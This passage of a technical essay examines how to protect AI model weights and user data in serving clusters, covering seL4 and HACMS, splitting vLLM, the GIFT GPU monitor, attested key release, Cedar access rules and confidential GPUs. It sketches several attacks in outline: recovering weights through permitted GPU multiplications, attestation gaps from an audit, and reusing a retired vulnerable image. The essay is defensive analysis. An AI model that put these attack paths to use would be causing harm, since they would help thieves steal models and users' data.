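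Much of the trusted side had no full proof. The engineers wrote several of its components in Ivory, a language that rules out memory errors but doesn't guarantee correct behaviour, and the network component in ordinary C. A hijacked network component could still tamper with packets, but the vehicle would reject forged commands because they lacked valid authentication.

The engineers also had to get the permissions right, and a system of this size has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, too many to set up reliably by hand. Klein and colleagues used CAmkES, a tool that turns a description of the components and their connections into a list of permissions. It also generates a machine-checked proof that the list allows the same connections between components as the description. A separate start-up program then sets up the permissions from this list, but the proof about that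 program covered a model of it, not its code.

HACMS is strong evidence that a boundary can hold against competent attackers who know the system well and have root access on the other side of it, but weaker evidence that it can hold against a state with years to spend on one target. DARPA excluded physical and hardware attacks, which would have ruled out the GPU memory attacks described earlier. Fisher says hackers also failed to break into the quadcopter at the DEF CON security conference several years later, but she thinks someone could probably still do it through the hardware.

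### What the proof added in 112 Linux flaws

HACMS doesn't show how much of the protection came from the proof and how much from the split. Biggs, Lee and Heiser tried to measure the two separately in *The Jury Is In* (2018). They took all 115 Linux flaws that had a "critical" severity score by late 2017 and asked what each would do on a hypothetical operating system with all of Linux's functions. Its kernel is seL4, and each driver, file system and network service runs as a separate process with few permissions.

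The three researchers judged each flaw by its effect on an imaginary bug-free application that needs a network connection, file storage and a display. They assumed the worst about every flaw. For example, if a description said that a flaw might allow arbitrary code to run, they assumed that an attacker could run it. Two of them scored each flaw independently, and the third decided when they disagreed. Three flaws had too little public information to score, which left 112.

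| Outcome on the seL4-based system | Flaws | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminated by splitting up the system | 33 | 29% | A flaw in a wireless USB driver that the application doesn't use |
| Eliminated only if the kernel is verified | 12 | 11% | A mistake in handling memory-page permissions, which the kernel has to do itself |
| Strongly mitigated: the application may lose a service, but no data leaks or changes | 19 | 17% | A hijacked network service that can only stop working, because the application encrypts and signs its traffic |
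| Weakly mitigated: an attacker may still read or change the application's data | 43 | 38% | A hijacked GPU |
| Unaffected | 5 | 4% | A touchscreen driver that can replace the phone's firmware |

Biggs and colleagues emphasize that 96% of the flaws would no longer be critical. I think the 40% that would disappear completely is the more useful number, because the 96% includes 43 flaws that would still let an attacker read or change data. Splitting up the system would eliminate 29% of the flaws even with an unverified microkernel, and the proof would eliminate about another 11%.

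The 11 points probably understate the proof's value. Biggs and colleagues scored one flaw at a time, but an attacker who has hijacked an isolated driver would look for a second flaw, in the kernel that confines it. In their slides, they assume one to five bugs per thousand lines of good code, which would mean 10 to 50 in an unverified kernel of 10,000 lines. If the attacker can exploit one of these, splitting up the system no longer helps. seL4's proof rules out such bugs, as long as its assumptions hold.

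The number of flaws is also small. Biggs and colleagues put the statistical uncertainty at about nine percentage points, but for a share as low as 11% the usual margin of error is closer to six. The proof's direct contribution could therefore be between about 5% and 17%.

Some of the scores are debatable too. In the text of the study, a file-system flaw can only make the application lose its files, because the application could have encrypted them with a key that the file system can't reach, but in the results table the same flaw also threatens the secrecy and integrity of the application's data. When a reader of Heiser's blog asked why two flaws in USB code had received different scores, Heiser replied that it was difficult to reconstruct the details after more than five years. All three researchers had ties to the group that built seL4. I don't think this changes the broad pattern, but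 the exact shares depend on judgments that other researchers might make differently.

### How far the evidence carries over to AI servers

The flaw study assumed an application with no bugs, so it measures how well an operating system protects a good program from other programs. That is the situation in a well-run GPU cloud or sandbox pool. But most of the known attacks on AI clusters began in the application or its settings, and little of the study applies to a serving engine that an attacker has already taken over.

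The study's treatment of GPUs also fits AI servers badly, since its imaginary application used a GPU only to draw on a screen. In *Microkernels Really Do Improve Security* (2018), on his blog microkerneldude, Heiser explains that most of the 43 weakly mitigated flaws let an attacker take control of the GPU, change what the user saw and perhaps trick them into typing a password. Of the 43, 27 were scored as damaging integrity and availability but not confidentiality. On an AI server, the GPU's memory holds the weights, so an attacker who controls the GPU can steal the model. Many of these flaws would therefore do much more harm there than the study suggests.

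HACMS is also a limited guide to AI clusters because the helicopter's camera software never needed the flight controls or the keys, so Boeing could isolate the untrusted code from everything important. PyTorch does need the weights, at least as developers use it today. Running a GPU worker in a virtual machine on seL4 would therefore be like the first step of the helicopter's conversion, which added no security.

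The mission computer also had few components, with fixed connections between them. On a cluster, the orchestrator starts and stops jobs all day, and the software changes constantly. Shi and colleagues count 7,500 changes to vLLM's code in one year and 244 libraries that it loads at runtime. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that their method becomes less useful when the architecture changes while the system is running, or when security depends on large trusted components. Both conditions apply to a GPU worker that holds the weights.

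The sandbox pool is much more like the helicopter. The code inside is untrusted, everything valuable can be kept outside, and the sandbox may need only one or two connections. The main difference is that the operator creates and destroys sandboxes continually, and seL4 has rarely been used this way. In a 2026 seL4 Summit abstract, Guangtao Zhu of UNSW Sydney calls the use of seL4 in large server environments "underexplored" and presents an early system for running short-lived, isolated services on it. Hypervisors such as SeKVM and Amazon's Nitro system are closer to what a sandbox pool needs because they already start and stop ordinary virtual machines.

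### Splitting an inference server

For containment to protect the weights on a serving machine, the operator has to separate the code that attackers can easily reach from the code that needs the weights. vLLM already does part of this by running its API server, engine core and GPU workers as separate processes. The API server, which handles web requests and loads the images that users send, doesn't need the weights.

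vLLM's developers made this split for speed and tidier code. As a security boundary it is weak, because the processes commonly share a container and a user account. A useful boundary would need four changes:

- The API server and engine core run in their own virtual machines, or at least under their own accounts.
- They have no access to the GPU's device files or to the storage that holds the model.
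- Every message between the parts is plain data, because a pickle would let a hijacked API server run code in the worker.
- A separate loader holds the decryption key and exits when the model is in place.

| Part | What it needs | What an attacker who takes it over gets |
|---|---|---|
| Network front end and tokenizer | Prompts, answers, a network connection | Users' prompts and answers, but not the weights |
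| Scheduler (vLLM's engine core) | Lists of requests and of GPU memory blocks | The power to stop requests or mix up users' data, as with Alice and Bob |
| Model loader | The key and the encrypted model file | The whole model and the key, but only while it runs |
| GPU worker | The plaintext weights and the GPU | The weights |

A separate loader would give only limited protection. In vLLM each worker loads its own share of the weights, but a worker that has the key can decrypt the whole file, not just that share. If the loader decrypted the weights instead, an attacker who later hijacked the worker would still find them in memory, but would not find a key that might also decrypt other copies of the model or other models. A separate loader would also keep the code that reads model files, which has had pickle flaws, away from the code that serves users.

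The GPU worker is still a large target. Shi and colleagues count 2.4 million lines of code and 18 publicly listed flaws in PyTorch, and 146,000 lines and 31 flaws in vLLM. The split would make the worker harder to reach, because an outsider's request would arrive only as numbers and scheduling instructions. That would have weakened many of the message-based attacks described earlier, but it would not protect against a malicious package like torchtriton, which the worker imports itself.

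Ordinary Linux can enforce most of this split, but an attacker confined to the front end would then have a reason to attack the kernel, which makes a verified hypervisor under the separate parts worth having. On a limited budget, it makes sense to split the server first, because a verified hypervisor under an undivided server protects that server's weights only from other machines' tenants.

### A smaller program in charge of the GPU

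Shi and colleagues went further and removed the serving engine's direct access to the GPU. In their system, GIFT, the serving engine, vLLM, runs in one virtual machine, and a monitor of 5,600 lines of Rust runs in another and has sole control of the GPUs. The monitor loads the weights and keeps a list of approved GPU programs. vLLM still controls what runs and when, but it can run programs only through the monitor, using an interface of 32 calls. Prompts and answers reach vLLM only in encrypted form, and the monitor decrypts them just before the GPU needs them.

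vLLM needed fewer than 120 changed lines to work this way, because its CPU code mostly moves data around without looking at it. The weights are now on the far side of a boundary from 2.4 million lines of PyTorch. A hijacked vLLM can't simply read them from its own memory.

GIFT relies on the hypervisor to keep the two virtual machines apart and to give the GPUs only to the monitor, so a verified hypervisor would support one of its main assumptions. The monitor has not been verified, but it is about half the size of seL4, so a proof is imaginable. Its virtual machine also contains other trusted code, presumably including an operating system and NVIDIA's driver.

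Shi and colleagues designed GIFT to keep users' data apart, not to protect the weights, and I suspect an attacker could still extract the weights through permitted requests. The monitor lets a GPU program combine one user's data with the weights, because inference requires it, and labels the result as that user's data. An attacker who controlled vLLM and also had a user account could ask the monitor to run single multiplications and return the results encrypted with that user's key. Suppose a layer's weights are the matrix with rows (3, 5) and (7, 2). Multiplying the input (1, 0) by this matrix gives the first row, and (0, 1) gives the second. Real inputs are messier, but an attacker who knows enough different inputs and their outputs can recover the matrix with algebra.

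A monitor meant to protect the weights would therefore have to be stricter. It could run only complete, approved sequences of GPU programs and release only the final tokens. Serving engines get much of their speed by rearranging the work, and this monitor would give them less freedom to do so.

### What the split costs in speed

Messages between isolated components take little time compared with the work on the GPU. *Why Change the Kernel When You Have seL4?* (Heiser, 2025) reports that a round trip between two processes on seL4 takes 986 processor cycles, of which the hardware requires 790. According to Red Hat's *vLLM V1* (2025), a small model can finish one step on an H100 GPU in about 5 milliseconds, or 15 million cycles on a 3-gigahertz processor. A hundred round trips per step would use less than 0.7% of one processor core's time.

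Two things could raise that figure. Messages between full virtual machines usually take longer than messages between seL4 processes, and the lock that lets one copy of seL4 run on several cores can add around 50% overhead to important operations, according to another of Zhu's abstracts for the seL4 Summit. Even at several times Heiser's figure, the delay would be short compared with a GPU step, especially for larger models, which take longer per step.

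Heiser also compared Linux with LionsOS, a small operating system built on seL4 and split into many components. LionsOS switches between components 15 times to handle one network packet, while Linux switches twice. LionsOS still used less processor time in his tests, which Heiser attributes to its simpler code. It has under 1,000 lines of shared networking code, compared with about a million in Linux. LionsOS targets embedded devices whose set of components hardly changes, and Heiser expects a general-purpose system to have higher overhead. He tested network speeds of up to 10 gigabits per second, well below those of AI clusters.

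The overhead rises when large amounts of data cross the boundary. Tokens are tiny, so the front end and tokenizer are easy to move out. The cached data from users' conversations is much larger, about 400 kilobytes per token for a model with 13 billion parameters, and serving engines sometimes move it to main memory to free space on the GPU. If vLLM kept this data in its own memory, GIFT would have to encrypt and decrypt all of it. The monitor avoids this by keeping the data in its own protected memory.

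With that design, GIFT reduced vLLM's maximum throughput by up to 4.1% on a server with eight A800 GPUs. The reduction was at most 2.3% for DistServe, another serving system. Shi and colleagues measured an overhead of up to 10.7% for a version that also uses confidential computing to protect users' data from the hypervisor.

Maintenance may burden developers more than the slowdown does. For each kind of GPU program, someone has to write down how data flows through it and help translate the program into a form that a checking tool can read. Shi and colleagues have done this for 29 families of programs, which cover the common models. When an engine's developers write a faster version of an important operation, the monitor will block it until someone repeats this work.

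## Can key management, scheduling and access control be verified on their own?

GIFT needs so much maintenance because its monitor sits in the tensor data path, where developers keep rewriting the code. A design that takes less work formally verifies only the control plane, especially key management, scheduling and access control, and leaves the data path unverified. AWS and several research groups have already verified parts of each. These proofs can help stop an attacker who steals the encrypted weights file or requests the key from the wrong machine, but they do little against one who takes over a server that is authorized to have the key.

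### Why engineers want to start here

Most control-plane code is small. The core of Cedar, an open-source language from AWS for writing access rules, has 15,693 lines of production Rust (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024, *How We Built Cedar*). The protocol that guards the top-level keys in AWS's key management service takes about 16,500 lines of Java. PyTorch is about 150 times as large as either.

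The rules for these components are also easier to write down. The access-control requirement "refuse every request that no rule permits" fits in one line of logic, but nobody has a precise rule for which of a serving engine's outputs reveal the model's weights. The access-control requirement will probably still be right after several generations of GPUs, while vLLM's code changes many times a day.

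Speed also matters little. A Cedar decision takes a median of 10 microseconds, far less than one step of a model on a GPU, and a server needs the weights key only when it loads the model. Verified code could be slower here without causing problems, though it isn't always. Cedar's mathematical model, which the team wrote to be easy to read, took 6 microseconds in the same tests.

Of the three, scheduling is the least suited to being verified on its own. Kubernetes is large and has thousands of add-on controllers (programs that start, stop and repair jobs), so researchers have mostly verified single controllers or simplified models.

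### How a server gets the key to the weights

The reference design from Pattern Labs and Anthropic protects the weights with two keys. A data key encrypts the weights file. A master key, which never leaves the key service, encrypts ("wraps") the data key, so the owner can store the wrapped key next to the file. A server then gets the weights in seven steps:

1. The server starts a trusted execution environment, and the hardware computes hashes of the boot code, the operating system and the serving program. These hashes are the measurement.
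2. The serving program generates a new pair of keys and keeps the private one in protected memory.
3. The hardware signs an attestation document that contains the measurement and the public key.
4. The program sends this document and the wrapped data key to the key service over an encrypted connection.
5. The key service checks the hardware's signature and compares the measurement with its policy, which lists the approved software.
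6. If both checks pass, the service unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the server's public key and sends it back.
7. The program decrypts the data key with its private key, and then decrypts the weights with the data key.

The host's operating system relays all these messages but can't use them, because only the protected environment has the private key. If the host put its own public key in the document, the hardware's signature would no longer match and the service would refuse.

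The rule for the key service is about as short as the page-ownership rule in the grant example. The service may send the data key only to a server whose measurement is validly signed and on the approved list.

The owner also has to decide where the service runs. The cloud provider's key service is the most convenient, but an attacker who takes over the provider or the owner's administrator account can edit the policy. Running the service on the owner's own machine prevents that attack. Running it inside the trusted execution environment protects the key further, because the key never leaves protected memory. RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this. In both cases the owner has to build the service, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that storing its keys safely and checking attestation documents correctly are hard. A small verified key service that many owners could share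 would therefore be more valuable than a proof about a cloud provider's service, which has had years of testing.

Owners can also keep the service offline except when servers need to load a model. This requires no proof and gives a thief much less time to request the key.

### What the proofs about keys cover

The best-known proof of this kind is for AWS's key management service. *A Machine-Checked Proof of Security for AWS Key Management Service* (Almeida, Barbosa and colleagues, 2019) proves the security of the protocol that manages the service's top-level keys, called domain keys. Encryption is done by hardware security modules, which are machines built to hold keys and erase them when the power goes off. Human operators approve changes such as adding a module. The proof covers an attacker who can change any message between the machines and bring in modules of their own.

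The theorem compares the real service with an imaginary one that encrypts a string of zeros in place of each message and keeps the message in a private table. The imaginary service's output reveals nothing except the message's length. If an attacker can't tell the two services apart, the real output reveals nothing more either. Almeida and colleagues proved that the attacker's chance of breaking the protocol is smaller than

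> 2 × ((q_ops + q_hid) · ε_sig + q_dom · ε_aead + ε_cr + ε_mrpke + ε_coll)

- q_ops, q_hid and q_dom are the largest numbers of operators, security modules and domain keys.
- ε_sig, ε_aead, ε_cr and ε_mrpke are the chances of breaking the digital signatures, the encryption under domain keys, the hash function and the public-key encryption.
- ε_coll is the tiny chance that two signature keys coincide.

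If there are 1,000 operators and modules, and an attacker has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of breaking the signature scheme, the signature part of the bound is about 1 in 2¹¹⁷. An attacker would be more likely to succeed by attacking something the theorem doesn't cover.

The protocol requires n operators to approve a change, and the proof assumes that any n operators include an honest one. If n is 2, two corrupt operators could break the protection. The protection could also fail through the Java code, which AWS tests against the protocol but has not proved correct. AWS does automatically check every change to the code to confirm that no API call returns an unencrypted domain key. This check needed only 323 annotations, so it enforces the most important rule with little effort.

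The theorem also covers only the top of the key hierarchy. It does not cover the policy that decides who may request a decryption, so the proof does not rule out the policy-editing attack.

The key service and the servers also depend on their encryption code. AWS's s2n-bignum library contains cryptographic routines written in assembly language. Its proofs cover the machine code itself, so users don't have to trust a compiler. *Formally verified AES-XTS* describes the library's largest proof so far, for a routine that encrypts stored data. AWS uses AES-XTS in its EBS storage volumes and Nitro cards. The proof covers all inputs from 16 bytes to 16 megabytes. It assumes that the model of the processor's instructions is accurate, which AWS checks with random tests on real chips.

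The library's developers also prove that routines run in constant time, so secret values do not affect which instructions run or which memory addresses they use. A neighbour who times a shared cache therefore learns nothing about the key, which closes part of the timing gap in the isolation theorems described earlier. By October 2025 they had proved this for every assembly routine then planned for AWS's main cryptographic library. For AES-XTS, the proof so far covers only the code that handles an incomplete final block.

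None of the attacks on AI clusters described earlier broke the encryption, so verified cryptography would probably not have stopped any of them. Its everyday benefit is letting engineers speed up the code without introducing mistakes.

### Reports that are valid and misleading

Step 5 works only if the measurement covers everything that can affect the serving program. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security company's audit of a service in which Meta's servers summarize WhatsApp messages inside trusted execution environments. Users' phones check the attestation here, but a key service would make much the same check. The auditors found 28 issues, eight of them of high severity, including these:

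- The system loaded configuration files after the hardware had taken the measurement. An insider could have used them to set LD_PRELOAD, the variable behind the NVIDIA toolkit escape, and so run hostile code behind a valid report.
- The measurement left out the ACPI tables, which describe a server's hardware to its operating system. A malicious hypervisor could have added an imaginary device with access to protected memory.
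- The phones accepted the firmware's own statement of its patch level, so an attacker with old, vulnerable firmware could have passed it off as current.
- The reports contained nothing unique to each connection. An attacker who broke into one server once could have copied its report and connection keys, then impersonated it indefinitely.

In the first two cases, a key service that accepted the same reports could have met its specification, since the measurement was on the approved list, and still given the key to an attacker. The other two cases show that the specification needs to cover the patch level and the freshness of the report.

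Before launch, Meta fully fixed 16 of the issues and partly fixed four. It left the other eight, which were low severity or informational. Trail of Bits concludes that testing with misbehaving components and malicious inputs would have caught many of the issues, much as Fonseca and colleagues' toolkit caught issues in verified distributed systems.

### Scheduling: "eventually reaches the desired state"

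A Kubernetes controller repeatedly compares the cluster with a description of what should be running, then corrects any difference. Sun, Ma and colleagues, in *Anvil*, show how this can go wrong with a controller for ZooKeeper, a service that other programs use to coordinate. Simplified, its code is:

```
if the network service does not exist:
    create the network service
    create the configuration
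create the replicas
```

If the controller crashes just after creating the network service, it restarts, finds that the service exists, and skips the configuration. It does this every time, so the configuration is never created.

Sun and colleagues built Anvil, a framework for writing controllers in Rust and proving that they avoid such failures. The property they prove is

> for every d: □(□desire(d) ⇒ ◇□match(d))

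- d is a description of what should be running.
- desire(d) means that d is the description currently in force.
- match(d) means that the cluster matches d.
- □ means "from now on, always", and ◇ means "now or at some later time".

The formula means that if people stop changing the description, the cluster will eventually match it and stay that way. It sets no deadline. The controller can crash any number of times, but the formula assumes that the crashes eventually stop, because a controller that never stops crashing can't finish its work. The proofs also assume that the Rust compiler, the operating system and a model of how Kubernetes' own interface behaves are correct.

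The team proved this property for three controllers, which manage ZooKeeper, the message broker RabbitMQ and the log collector Fluent Bit. The proofs took 4.5 to 7.4 lines per line of code and exposed bugs in the widely used controllers that the team used as references. In May 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms's copy of the project's page, work on Kubernetes' built-in controllers was under way.

This work is useful for reliability. *Garen* (2026) analyses 51 consistency bugs in Kubernetes controllers and reports that many remain unresolved, partly because maintainers often reject fixes that would slow the system down or break existing setups. This work contributes much less to security. An attacker who can submit jobs, as in ShadowRay, changes the description itself, so a proved controller would restart the attacker's cryptocurrency miner whenever it crashed. The property also covers only the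 items in the description, so a cluster can match it while also running a hostile program that the description doesn't include.

No published proof appears to show that a Kubernetes scheduler keeps tenants separate. Besides the property above, Sun and colleagues proved that the RabbitMQ controller never changes the number of replicas in an unsafe way, which is unrelated to tenant separation. *KUBEDIRECT* (2026) presents a faster way for Kubernetes to start jobs, with a check that the right number of containers will eventually run. *Kivi* (2023) describes a tool that searches for harmful interactions between controllers, including the scheduler, but it uses simplified models of them because Kubernetes' source code is so large.

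The missing rule is easy to state. For workload (b), the GPU cloud, a strict version would be

> □(for all running programs a and b: server(a) = server(b) ⇒ tenant(a) = tenant(b))

so two programs on one server always belong to the same tenant. A scheduler that never starts anything satisfies this rule, and one that puts every tenant on the same server could satisfy Anvil's, so a cluster needs both.

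Engineers could enforce the separation rule without verifying the scheduler. The scheduler would propose a server, and a small verified checker would refuse it if another tenant's program is there, as SeKVM's core checks the memory pages that Linux proposes. The Cedar project already has an extension that applies its policies to Kubernetes requests. The hard part is making sure every request goes through the checker, because an attacker might bypass it by sending commands directly to an exposed kubelet, like the one in SemiAnalysis's worst case.

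*WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) puts a similar check in hardware, directly in front of an accelerator. Normally, software starts a matrix multiplication by writing the addresses of the inputs, weights and output into the accelerator one at a time, and the accelerator runs whatever it has received. In WADJET, a separate board approves each job by encrypting the complete list of 12 writes together with a sequence number. A hardware gate decrypts the list, checks that nobody has altered it or used it before, and only then starts the job.

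El-Hadedy proved that the part of the gate that releases jobs works correctly for all inputs, using the hardware design. In a test with a small language model, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of 14,700 altered or repeated ones, and it added about ten microseconds to the start of each job. A hijacked scheduler could therefore not change an output address or repeat an old job. The test ran on a small programmable chip, and using the idea on GPUs would require approving jobs as fast as a serving engine creates them. An approving board that accepted whatever the engine proposed would add no security. The gate also doesn't check the data at the addresses, so an attacker who can write to memory could still replace the weights.

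### Access control and the people who write the rules

Access control has the most mature proofs of the three parts. Cedar's rules either permit or forbid something. Here are two rules for a cluster that stores several teams' models:

```
permit(principal, action == Action::"LoadModel", resource)
when { resource.owner == principal.team };

forbid(principal, action == Action::"LoadModel", resource)
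unless { context.attested };
```

The permit rule lets a team's jobs load that team's models. The forbid rule blocks any server that has not passed attestation. Cedar allows a request only if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does.

Disselkoen and colleagues proved this behaviour in Lean, a proof assistant. They also proved that the order of the rules never changes the decision and that every decision finishes. The proofs apply to a 1,673-line model of Cedar, not to the Rust code that customers run. Every day, the team generates millions of random rules and requests and checks that the model and the Rust code give the same answers. The proofs exposed four bugs, and the testing exposed another 21. InfoQ's *Cedar Joins CNCF Sandbox* (2026) says that this rigour ensures the engine "behaves exactly as intended". That claim is too strong, because the team has tested the Rust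 code but not proved it correct.

The Cedar team considered running the Lean program itself, but few programmers know Lean and it lacks many libraries. In 2024, the tools for verifying Rust code directly couldn't yet handle code like Cedar's.

AWS went further and replaced the engine that checks requests to its own cloud. *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* describes four years of work to build the new engine in Dafny, a language for writing code and proofs together. AWS deployed it in 2024 and says it now handles over 1.2 billion requests per second. This shows that verified access control can work at a scale far beyond any AI cluster. The new engine behaves the same as the old one, so a rule that granted too much access before still does.

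Cedar's security guide states that customers are responsible for the rules. When a rule causes an error, Cedar ignores that rule and decides with the others. If someone misspells the condition in the forbid rule as `context.attestd`, the rule fails on every request and servers without attestation can load models, even though the engine is working as specified. Cedar's validator catches such misspellings, but only if the customer describes their data in a schema and runs the validator before using the rule.

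Analysis tools can find subtler mistakes. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that compares two sets of rules and, in about 75 milliseconds on average, either proves that they allow the same requests or produces a request that they treat differently. This is a good way to check that a tidied-up policy still allows the same requests, but it can't show that the original policy was what the owner wanted.

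Flaws in the software around the engine can also change the requests or rules that the engine evaluates. CedarJava lets Java programs use Cedar, and in June 2026 its developers fixed a flaw that vuln.today's *CedarJava CVE-2026-55772* (2026) lists with a severity of 8.8 out of 10. If an application passed on labels that a user had chosen, the user could pick a reserved name and make the engine treat ordinary data as a reference to some other person or object. Miggo's *CVE-2026-55773* covers a related flaw, in which a user could insert "|| true" ("or true") into a rule and make it apply to everyone. Both flaws were outside the part of Cedar that the proofs cover, and they affected only applications that built requests or rules from user input in particular ways.

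### When every check is correct

Suppose the key service, the scheduler and the access rules all work as intended, but the approved serving image contains one of SGLang's pickle flaws. A server starts the image, passes attestation and receives the key. An attacker then takes over the serving engine with a malicious message. The hardware measured the software when it started, so the measurement is still valid and even a new attestation would not expose the attacker.

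Removing the image from the approved list stops new servers from getting the key, but someone has to remember to do it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attack in which a thief starts a retired image with a known flaw, lets it obtain the key, then exploits the flaw to steal the weights. An attacker who tampers with the approved image while the owner is building it can steal the weights without a flaw. To detect the tampering, the parties can each build the image from the same source code and check that the results are identical.

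Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) accept this limit in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*. Their system, Omega, runs AI agents inside a confidential VM and puts the software that launches agents and checks their actions against a policy at a higher privilege level, where the agents can't tamper with it. Nobody has formally verified this control-plane design. Omega checks each component before using it, but they assume that the component then behaves as expected, and Omega doesn't defend against its later compromise.

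A stolen credential causes the same problem for access control. Cedar relies on the application to identify users, so a request with a stolen but valid credential, like those taken from Hugging Face, looks the same as a genuine one. Narrow rules can still reduce the damage. Under the forbid rule above, a thief using the credential from a laptop couldn't load the model, because the laptop would fail attestation, but a thief on a hijacked server belonging to the right team could.

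### 500 replicas of one model

Suppose a company serves one model from 500 replicas, all holding the same weights. Each replica handles 40 conversations at a time, so 20,000 users are online. Each user's stored conversations are encrypted with a separate key, which the user's phone sends to whichever replica is serving that user. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes a connection that could carry such a key. The phone checks the server's attestation, then sets up an encrypted session that ends inside the trusted execution environment.

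An attacker who hijacks one replica gets all of the weights, because the replica needs them to answer any user. The attacker also gets the data of the 40 users that replica is serving, or 0.2% of those online. Encrypting each replica's copy of the weights with a different key wouldn't help, because every copy is the same after decryption. The company can protect users' later conversations by changing their keys after the break-in, but it can't take back the weights.

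The 0.2% depends on who decides which keys a replica gets. If the key service held every user's key and gave any of them to any approved replica, the hijacked one could ask for all 20,000. The approval has to come from the user's phone or from a router that the replica doesn't control, because an attacker could make the replica report that it is serving everyone. A verified key service could then enforce a short rule that replica r receives user u's key only if u's phone has approved r.

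Time also increases the damage. If the router sends each new conversation to a random replica, a user who starts k conversations during the break-in reaches the hijacked replica at least once with probability

> 1 − (499/500)^k

For 100 conversations, the figure is about 18%. If the router always sent each user to the same replica, it would stay at 0.2% however long the break-in lasted. So a scheduling choice that usually affects only speed can also affect how many users an attacker reaches. Sending each user to the same replica would weaken privacy, though, because the router would have to recognize returning users, while WhatsApp's design hides their network addresses from Meta.

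The replicas also run the same image, so the same attack will probably work on all of them. If the flaw is in the code that reads requests, the attacker can keep sending malicious requests until the router has delivered one to each replica. Separate user keys make this theft slower and easier to notice, but only detection or a fix would stop it. An attacker needs to hijack only one replica to steal the weights, so protecting them requires limits on the replica itself, such as a cap on how much data it can send out. The next section covers these limits.

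### What the design can guarantee

| Property | Can a verified control plane guarantee it? | Main condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| A thief who copies the encrypted weights file can't read it | Yes | The thief can't edit the key service's policy |
| A server running unapproved software never gets the key | Yes | The measurement covers everything the server loads, and the hardware signs it honestly |
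| A request that the rules refuse never goes through | Yes | Every request passes through the authorization engine |
| Two tenants never share a server | Yes, in principle | Every way of starting a job passes through a verified checker |
| A replica gets only the keys of users who approved it | Yes | The approval comes from outside the replica |
| The weights stay secret after an attacker hijacks an approved replica | No | The replica needs them in plaintext |
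| One replica keeps its users' data apart | No | The unverified serving engine does this |
| The model's answers are correct | No | The tensor data path computes them |
| Someone with a stolen credential gets nothing | No | The request is valid under the rules |
| The service keeps running | No | The proof about AWS's keys lets an attacker make the system unresponsive, and Anvil's assumes that failures stop |

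Even the properties marked "yes" were proved separately, in different tools. Almeida and colleagues proved the key protocol in EasyCrypt, AWS proved AES-XTS in HOL Light and its authorization engine in Dafny, Cedar's proofs are in Lean, and Anvil's are in Verus. Nobody has connected these proofs, and each assumes something that another program has to provide. For instance, the proof about AWS's keys assumes that the encryption is secure, but the AES-XTS proof shows only that one routine follows its published standard. Engineers would have to rely on tests for the connections between the pieces, and CedarJava's flaws were in a connection of this kind.

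## How can weights and user data be protected while unverified code is processing them?

Once a replica has its decryption key, the weights stay in plaintext in its GPUs for as long as it serves users, and most of the code around them is unverified. Engineers can still limit what an attacker gains by taking over that code. They can block the host's operating system and hypervisor from accessing the memory that holds the weights, check which programs the GPU runs and whose data they access, or cap how much data can leave the servers. Each measure relies on some component being correct, which can be as small as a few lines of logic or as large as a whole GPU with its firmware.

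### Shutting out the host

NVIDIA offers a trusted execution environment on its Hopper GPUs, such as the H100 and H200, and on the newer Blackwell generation. It works together with a confidential VM on the server's processor. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes the GPU's half as a protected region of GPU memory behind hardware firewalls, which block the host and the cloud's administrators. The confidential VM checks the GPU before trusting it with the weights, in steps that Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, set out in detail:

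1. Software in the virtual machine sends the GPU a random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
2. The GPU signs a report that contains this number and measurements of its firmware. It creates the signing key when it boots, and a permanent key inside the chip vouches for it.
3. The software checks the signatures and compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes.
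4. The driver encrypts the weights with a key that only it and the GPU share, and puts them in a buffer of ordinary memory.
5. The GPU copies the encrypted weights by DMA and decrypts them inside the protected region.

The hypervisor can read the buffer but doesn't have the key. On Blackwell, the hardware also encrypts the traffic between GPUs over NVLink.

Published measurements of the slowdown from confidential computing differ by a factor of more than 50. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran each test on the same server with the protection on and off. The last row of the table comes from Schambach and colleagues, who tested an older GPU.

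| Test | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Serving on one B200, tuned | under 1% |
| Serving a 229-billion-parameter model on four B200s, tuned | about 1.5% |
| Serving the same model on eight B200s, tuned | about 3% |
| Training on eight B200s | 10% to 13% |
| Serving on one B200 with SGLang as shipped | 35% to 39% |
| Serving an 8-billion-parameter model on one H200 | 35% to 63% |

Most of the difference comes from how often the CPU sends the GPU an instruction. Every launch of a GPU program goes through an encrypted channel to the GPU System Processor, which increases the launch time from about 3.5 microseconds to 15.7. Asad and Grunseid simulated one step of a model that launches 181 programs, and the step took 2.4 times as long with the protection on. When they recorded the whole step so that the GPU could replay it from one command, it took only 4% longer. Training benefits less from this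 because its GPUs exchange large amounts of data, all of which the hardware has to encrypt.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor that benefits from low figures. But they also report the high figures, and their explanation fits the H200 result, where the performance loss shrank as the GPU handled more requests at once. They did not measure traffic between servers, so the loss for a model spread over several machines is unknown.

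Loading time is not a serious obstacle. A single processor core does the encryption for each GPU, which limits transfers to about 10 gigabytes a second per GPU. At that rate, eight GPUs could load an 810-gigabyte model in about ten seconds if the storage were fast enough.

The trusted computing base is still large. It includes everything inside the confidential VM and the GPU's firmware, which outsiders can't check because NVIDIA keeps the code private. The environment also doesn't protect against people with legitimate access. Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can open a root shell inside a confidential VM with the ordinary command `kubectl exec`. Their system releases keys only to an application it has measured, and it disables memory dumps in the guest's kernel. These measures make the administrator's access harder to misuse, but they require trusting the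 guest's kernel to enforce the ban on memory dumps.

Trusted execution environments and verified hypervisors partly solve the same problem. A verified hypervisor gives a tenant good reason to trust the software that separates the virtual machines, while a trusted execution environment removes the need to trust that software, even if the cloud provider has replaced it with a malicious version. A verified hypervisor is still useful underneath a trusted execution environment, which doesn't keep the service running and protects only the machines that use it.

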